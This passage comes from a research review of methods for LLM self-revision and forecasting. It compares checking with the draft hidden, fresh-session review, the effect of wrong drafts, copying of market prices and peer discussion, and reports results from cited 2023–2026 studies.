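| Share of listed items that were correct | Easier lists | Harder lists |
|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 17% | 12% |
| Checked with the draft in view | 29% | 15% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 36% | 21% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered separately | 32% | 22% |

Most of the gain came from the checking itself on the easier lists and from hiding the draft on the harder ones. On the easier lists, the factored version reduced the average number of wrong items from 2.95 to 0.79, but it also reduced the average number of correct items from 0.59 to 0.38.

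In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested a version suited to longer work, in which a fresh session receives the finished draft but not the conversation that produced it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%.

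The fresh session's advantage was statistically significant only over the second review. Song had first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. This is weak support for fresh sessions, and all the reviews missed most of the errors. But the errors were planted, so the original session presumably contained no reasoning that supported them. A fresh session may help more with mistakes that the model's own earlier reasoning supports.

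*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also hides the draft during a check, and gives a reason not to repeat checks indefinitely. As a correction loop continued, models became worse at recognising the correct answers still in it. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because answers that a model recognises as correct leave the loop early.

### Telling a model that the draft is wrong

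Instead of hiding a draft, the prompt can tell the model to assume that it is wrong. The closest test comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. Their models solved difficult problems alone, and then again after reading a wrong solution that they had instructions to check. These are the results on 21 problems from a 2025 maths competition:

| Accuracy | Alone | With a wrong draft |
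|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The strongest models lost little or nothing, while the smallest one tested lost about two thirds of its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues then stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Accuracy still fell well below what the models reached alone, except on a test of general knowledge. On a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions also resembled the wrong draft in structure more than their unaided solutions did, so a model can reject an answer and still follow the approach that led to it.

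Every draft labelled as wrong in that test was wrong. In ordinary use, "assume that your first answer is wrong" would also apply to right answers, and for an accurate model it would be false most of the time. Nobody measured that harm directly in these experiments, but the earlier Llama-2 result suggests a risk, since the model lost far more accuracy when the revision prompt implied serious problems than when it neutrally asked for a check. People who assumed that their first estimate was off the mark gained a little accuracy, but only because the researchers averaged their two estimates.

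Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On a set of ten competition problems, this raised its accuracy with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft, but the model also became worse at using correct drafts. In another method, the model planned a strategy without seeing the draft and then kept only the draft's useful steps. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in many cases. With Nemotron-32B, it was more accurate than solving the problems without a draft, but often it wasn't, and then discarding the draft would have taken less computation.

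### Review by another model

The wrong drafts in that experiment usually came from other models, so a reviewer can follow another model's mistake. There is some evidence that authorship still matters. Song cites work by Tsui (2026) in which 14 open models often corrected an error presented as someone else's but left the same error alone in their own output. A fresh session of the same model that isn't told who wrote the draft should get much of the benefit of reviewing someone else's work.

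A different model can add different knowledge. *Beyond Output Critique* has a model describe the task before revising its answer, and it also tested smaller models with descriptions written by a larger one. It reports that the larger model's descriptions more than doubled accuracy on average for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which could still see their first answers. A stronger model's help would probably have been useful before the first answer too, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of review itself. The studies of correlated mistakes also found that reviewer models from different companies share many errors.

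The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the value of a revision depends on what information is available to the second pass but not the first.

### Hiding the group's running result

In a group discussion, the software could withhold the vote count or the average while still letting members read one another's arguments. Two experiments provide indirect evidence about this approach. Kaesberg's debating agents became less accurate when they shared their reasoning but not their solutions. In Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a final model given the reasoning from several forecasting runs, but not their probabilities, did worse than a plain average of those probabilities.

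Neither experiment hid only the group's total. Murphy's result is also preliminary, has no published figures, and compares a model with a formula. A fair test of hiding would compare the same model with and without the numbers. Hiding other people's forecasts improved the consensus on Estimize. We can reasonably infer that hiding forecasts would also help models that copy what they see, but these experiments don't test that.

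### Models that see a market or crowd forecast

Some models do copy the estimates they are shown. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real events, includes the market's forecast in the prompt for some entrants. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point. This copying made GPT-4.5 the top-ranked model on market questions, ahead of newer models. The prices were usually about ten days old, so copying more recent ones could have worked better.

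Seeing a market price clearly helps a model that has little other information. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models market data, news, both or neither for 100 events. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither, and forecasts made with market data alone were nearly as good as those made with both.

The models in Yang and colleagues' study followed the market prices without copying them. On propositions that turned out to be true, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, which Yang and colleagues call conservatism. That comparison makes any caution look like a mistake, because it includes only events that happened. Over all 1,367 events in the main dataset, GPT-5's stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the market's did, so some of the caution may have been justified. The two Brier scores were nearly the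 same, at 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market.

It is harder to tell whether models make good use of an estimate they are shown. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 events, then showed them the median human forecast and asked them to update as they saw fit.

| Brier score | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and median |
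|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but a plain average did significantly better than their own judgement about how far to move. These models are old, and the experiment had no control in which they reconsidered without seeing the human figure. The missing control doesn't affect the comparison with the average, which is more useful here.

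A model can improve a market's forecast even when its own forecast is less accurate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions on which the best model's Brier score was about 25% higher (worse) than the external forecast's. Combining model and external forecasts with weights learned from past questions still improved on the external forecast by 3.35%. The improvement was larger where few people were trading or forecasting.

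This suggests keeping the price out of the model's prompt and combining its forecast with the price afterwards. Suppose the price is 60% and the model would forecast 80% without it. Averaging the two gives 70%. If the model instead forecasts 61% with the price in view, the average is 60.5%, which includes almost none of the model's own information. The advantage of hiding the price is an inference, because none of these studies compared a formula applied to blind forecasts with the same formula applied to forecasts made with the price in view. If the forecast won't be combined with the price, hiding the price just makes the answer worse.

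Copying is a bigger problem when the purpose is to test the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that comparing a model with a market is circular if the model can look up the market price, and proposes scoring the model on how much it improves on the crowd's forecast.

### Revision with no new evidence

When a model has no new information, the tests favour making several separate attempts over rereading one. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its own solutions, while a majority vote over independent solutions became more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most harmed by wrong drafts, but the four models in *Beyond Output Critique* also lost more right answers than they gained when they simply revised their work.

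This remedy hides the first answer while the same model makes a fresh attempt, then combines the two answers. The gain comes from combining them, as it did with people's second guesses. The fresh answer should be about as accurate as the first on average, so simply replacing the first with it gains nothing.

Majority voting doesn't work for long reports or computer programs, and starting again throws away good work. For these, the evidence favours checking individual facts with the draft out of view, which has direct support, though from a 2023 model. A review in a fresh session is a sensible addition. The case for choosing it over one ordinary review is mostly inference, but Song's result is a decent reason not to ask for a second review in the same conversation.

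### Revision after new evidence

How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on the estimate itself. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report arrives that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A judge who saw only the report and started from even odds would say 75%. Hiding the earlier estimate therefore makes sense only if a later step takes it into account.

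Murphy tested a method that hid the running probability from the model. The model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. In some versions, it could also see notes on the earlier evidence. Bayes' rule then combined the ratings with the starting probability. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. An agent that saw its running estimate and updated it in the ordinary way scored 70.4 on the same evidence.

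The formula may have done worse because a rating from 0 to 10 is a crude measure of evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding earlier estimates. But Murphy chose the formula's settings after seeing the results, which should have helped it.

In the main experiment, agents searched the web and either did or didn't keep notes containing their current probability and a summary of the evidence. The notes raised the overall score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and made no significant difference for GPT-5.4. Agents could still make large revisions when their earlier estimate was visible. In one run, an agent raised its probability that a reference website would adopt the name "Gulf of America" from 5% to 65% after opening a single page, and ended at 28%.

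Nearly all of the improvement came on questions where the agents also saw a market price. Without notes, all three models had scored lower on those questions than they would have by repeating the price. Perhaps the notes helped by keeping the agents close to a good first number. The experiment can't confirm this, because it added the number and the written summary together.

The evidence favours keeping the earlier estimate in view, along with the reasons for it. The notes as a whole were tested on three models and helped two of them, but the conclusion that the number itself should stay is an inference. If the new evidence is itself a forecast, such as a market price, it is probably better to record the model's own forecast first and then average the two.

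### Revision after hearing peers

When a model sees its peers' answers, hiding its own earlier answer can do more harm than anchoring would. Gemma and Qwen3.5-4B gave way to their peers far more often when their earlier answers were hidden. But Llama-3.1-8B gave way less, and Qwen3.5-27B was much harder to correct when its own wrong answer was visible. Whether to show the answer therefore depends on whether the model or its peers are more likely to be right, and usually nobody knows that in advance.

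One remedy is to record each member's first answer before the discussion and include it in a formula afterwards, regardless of what the members decide. Several results support parts of this approach. Independent drafts improved later debates in one small model, and a scoring rule that counted first answers did better than a vote on the final ones. No experiment has tested the parts together while showing each member's own answer in some runs and hiding it in others.

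For copies of one model with the same information, the evidence favours voting on the first answers without discussion, since debate usually adds little. Discussion can help more when members have different knowledge. Until someone tests the alternatives on the models in question, members in such discussions should probably still be shown their own earlier answers and reasons. Peers can still correct them with evidence, whereas a member that can no longer see its own answer may adopt whichever answer it is shown.

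If the peers are known to be better informed, it may be better to give the final decision to a model that has not answered the question itself, because people who couldn't form an opinion of their own combined other people's estimates better than people who could. This is still an inference for language models. The model would see the question and could form an opinion as it read, so a plain average or median is safer when the answers are numbers.
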